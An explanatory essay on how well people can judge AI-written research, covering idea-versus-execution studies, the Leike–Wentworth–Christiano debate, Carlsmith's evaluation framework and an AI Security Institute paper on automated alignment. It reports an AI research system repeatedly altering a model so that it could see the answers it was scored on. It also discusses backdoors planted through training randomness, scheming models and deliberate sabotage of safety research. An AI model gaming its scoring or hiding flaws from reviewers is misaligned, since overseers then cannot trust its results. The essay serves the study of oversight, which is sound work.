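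For the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas. Each researcher picked some topics and was randomly assigned a proposal on one of them. Twenty-four of the proposals came from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers could adjust details of the experiment but not the method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers on their results. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from.

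| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended lower on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that the AI's proposals looked better than they were, but weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

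Part of the fall may be luck. The AI ideas that the researchers carried out had initially scored 6.0 for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. Scores that are high by luck tend to drop on a second scoring, but this half-point difference cannot account for a drop of almost two points.

The most discouraging result, reported in an appendix, is that an idea's overall score before the experiment had a correlation of −0.09 with its score afterwards for AI ideas, and 0.16 for human ideas. With so few projects, the true correlation could be moderately positive, and disagreement among reviewers would lower the measured value. Even so, it is probably low, and in the model of choosing the best-looking of *n* options, a low correlation means that a long list helps little. If *r* is 0.1, someone who picks the best-looking of 100 proposals can expect a project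 only 0.25 standard deviations better than average (0.1 × 2.51). Someone who carried out just two proposals, and judged the results with *r* = 0.8, could expect the better-looking one to be 0.45 standard deviations above average.

The AI agent wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct.

### What a proposal leaves out

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the missing results would be good. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper", but admitted that the method might not work at all. Once there were results, almost every reviewer discussed them. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did hardly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

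Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed weaknesses they could in principle have spotted earlier, such as a missing comparison with existing methods or a need for a lot of computing power. One AI proposal relied on data that did not exist, which a search would have revealed. Another planned to have native speakers of several languages rate the results, and a reviewer praised this plan. The researcher carrying it out replaced the speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a later reviewer complained that no people had checked the output. Researchers made the same kind of replacement for six of the 24 AI ideas and none of the human ideas. Leaving out those six did not change the main result.

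More careful reading would have caught the imaginary data, but it could not have shown whether a new prompt works better than a simple one. A family reading an AI's plan for a trip to Lisbon has the same difficulty judging a rooftop dinner at sunset. They will picture a clear evening and judge the dinner, though how the evening turns out may depend mostly on the weather.

The two studies covered only research ideas about prompting, and the AI they used is now several generations old. Newer models may propose more realistic experiments, or describe bad ones more convincingly.

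A proposal contains some clues about how it will turn out. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) used pairs of ideas from conference papers whose results were known. An AI system trained on 6,000 such pairs picked the more successful idea in 77 per cent of 1,585 newer pairs. On ideas about language it was right only 64 per cent of the time, but that was still far better than 25 human experts did. Other models did no better than guessing, even when they could look up related papers. Like a hiring formula fitted to past employees, the system had the advantage of learning from what had worked rather than from what reviewers liked. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains smaller models to do the same, so that researchers can shorten a list of ideas before they test any.

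### Running the idea instead of reading it

If experiments are quick and cheap, nobody needs to judge the proposals beforehand. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an AI proposes ideas, turns them into code and runs the code on many computers at once. The results guide the next round of proposals.

On one task, the system improved a method for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, raising the model's accuracy from 48.0 to 69.4 per cent within ten rounds. The best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8 per cent. On the other task, it cut the time needed to train a small language model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took only 2.1 minutes. Feeding back results helped more than adding ideas. Three rounds of 80 ideas did better than 240 ideas written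 without feedback.

People still had to specify what counted as success, and the AI found gaps in what they wrote. During development, it repeatedly changed the language model so that the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues closed this gap and, on the other task, put the scoring code where the AI could not change it. They also used the results as a reward to train the AI that wrote the ideas. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because it settled on a few simple changes that were easy to carry out.

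### The research that the premise was meant for

Unlike training time and test accuracy, an AI's trustworthiness is not easy to measure, and Leike hoped AI would help people assess it. *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* suggests that people could build an AI that does alignment research at least as well as they do, and spend their own time judging its work, instead of having to solve the whole alignment problem. The results would help them align the next, more capable AI.

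Leike knew that football matches and telephones do not prove that alignment research is easy to judge, so he added another argument. If alignment research were not easy to judge, a person who solved the alignment problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to find a solution alone. This explains why people need to be able to judge such research, but it does not show that they can. Leike also described flaws that would be easy to miss. For example, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant hidden behaviour in a model, and a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the code. When code is too risky to run, rewriting it may be easier than finding its flaws.

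Wentworth replied that choosing proposals that look good to reviewers also selects proposals that fool them. Of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would take for a good alignment plan, Wentworth expected only a tiny fraction to work, because actually working is a second, demanding condition.

Christiano pointed out that by the same count, plans written by people would fail too, since the count doesn't depend on who wrote a document or how well the reader can check it. He thought a writer can easily fool someone who reads a plan quickly, but when readers have a long time and well-informed critics point out the holes, honest good work soon becomes the easier way to impress them. The gap in difficulty between producing work and judging it also varies by field. It is very large in mathematics, large in physics and computer science, and small in fields where everything rests on complicated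 judgements. Christiano placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with some kinds of alignment research much easier to judge than others.

Wentworth agreed that work is easier to judge in some fields than in others, and thought this was clearly because researchers in those fields have precise definitions of what they study. He argued that alignment has none yet for its central concepts. Christiano answered that people can recognise a good definition much more easily than they can invent one.

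In the discussion, Leike distinguished two versions of the premise. The strong version, which Leike thought unlikely, is that people never approve a bad alignment plan. The weaker version is that people with an AI's help are better at finding flaws than the AI is at hiding them. Under either version, people can reject many good plans without losing much, because an AI can always write more.

The execution study supports Wentworth's worry when reviews are quick. Reviewers spent about half an hour on each proposal, and their scores poorly predicted the results. The study does not test Christiano's claim about long reviews with critics, and nobody seems to have tested that claim on alignment plans.

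### The work, or whatever produced it

Wentworth saw one reason to trust people's plans more than an AI's, which is that people know how they arrived at their plans and can often show others their reasoning. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) develops the distinction between output-focused evaluation, which examines the work itself, and process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever produced it. For example, a reader who cannot follow a string theory textbook can still learn something from the fact that respected physicists wrote it.

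People usually judge research both by checking the work and by considering whether they trust its author. A scientist who reads a colleague's paper checks the argument, but also knows that the colleague was probably trying to get it right. There is less reason to assume this of an AI. It may have learned to please its readers, in which case they have to rely more on checking the work itself.

Evidence about an AI's process can come from its behaviour on tasks where people know the answers, or from tools that show what is going on inside it. But an AI may do honest work only on tasks people can check. Carlsmith therefore describes process-focused evaluation as a problem of predicting how an AI's behaviour carries over from those tasks to ones people can't check.

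Carlsmith also sorts research by how people can check it. In some areas, researchers only need to see whether a number goes up, as in the training task that took 35.9 minutes. In ordinary empirical science, they have to interpret results, but they can settle many disputes with another experiment. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, as in philosophy, where disagreements often last for centuries.

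Much alignment research is empirical, such as experiments on whether a monitor catches a model that cheats. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that people can judge this work about as well as they judge biology or physics. Carlsmith expects people to be worst at judging conceptual alignment research, which includes working out which dangers to look for and whether separate results add up to a convincing case that a model is safe.

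The studies by Si and colleagues fit this division well. The same kinds of reviewers judged the same kinds of ideas before and after the experiments, but only afterwards did they have results to discuss. Until someone runs the experiment, reviewers have to judge even an empirical proposal by reasoning about it.

Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical work first. Large numbers of AI researchers could then test ways of checking conceptual work, for example by finding out whether a debate between two AIs helps people reach the right answer. Carlsmith acknowledges that such tests are hardest to run where they matter most. Researchers can see whether a debate helps with questions that have known answers, but they have to assume that it helps equally with the rest.

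### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

The UK government's AI Security Institute is more pessimistic. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine AI agents that study whether the next model is safe. The project ends with an estimate of the chance that the next model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone.

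Scientists in other fields recover from such mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, but they abandoned the idea after experiments and then Einstein's theory. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, because a mistaken estimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Si and colleagues needed about 100 hours per project to find out which ideas worked, whereas the equivalent experiment in alignment would be to give a powerful AI the opportunity to do serious harm and see whether it does.

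People also make errors in alignment research, but the paper's abstract gives four reasons why errors in AI-written work would be harder to catch. Some of these reasons have better evidence than others.

Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. This is well supported, since such training has repeatedly produced work that exploits its judges. The closest parallel is the flawed experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which the reward model could not check the answers. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with questions whose answers people cannot check either.

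AI agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers will not think to look for them. In the paper's example, an agent tests whether a model is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Reviewers do tend to overlook what they have not thought of, but unfamiliar work may also make them more suspicious. The students who chose between drone designs distrusted the ones that looked strange. Differences between people and AI can also help, as they did when researchers pooled the diagnoses of doctors and AI systems. Unfamiliar mistakes are most dangerous when people have to find them without a second opinion.

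The solution to alignment might rest on arguments that people cannot follow, though this is only a prediction so far. In mathematics, people can sometimes rely on such arguments. They can rely on OpenAI's proof about the Fourier transform, for example, because a computer has checked it and the theorem is short. But the computer needed a precisely stated theorem to check the proof against, and nobody has yet turned "this model will not deceive us" into a statement that a computer could prove. Until somebody does, people will have little basis for accepting an argument they cannot follow except their trust in the AI that wrote it.

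Finally, agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on one assumption and are wrong exactly when it is false, that chance is 20 per cent. A reviewer could find no fault in any of the papers and still be far too confident in their conclusion.

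The 4,000 ideas that shrank to 200 show how much one AI repeats its ideas, but not whether it repeats its errors. Human researchers also share assumptions, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, but it is new that one model could write most of a field's papers. The paper's introduction adds a fifth reason, that agents could produce so much research that nobody could trace how it all fits together.

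Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure these problems. Researchers could give an AI the notes from a project that finished after the AI's training data ends, ask it to continue the work and compare its conclusions with the project's. They could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can check, with and without an AI's help. One team could also hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, working with AI agents, tries to find them. This last test would come close to the long review with critics that Christiano had in mind.

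All four reasons apply even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the research. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside. Carlsmith considers it and thinks that missing it would generally be more serious than missing an honest error, because a scheming AI would design its sabotage to undermine safety work. Carlsmith would first look for a different plan. If people had to use such an AI anyway, they would need to rely on checking the work itself, which Carlsmith expects to go better for empirical than for conceptual research.
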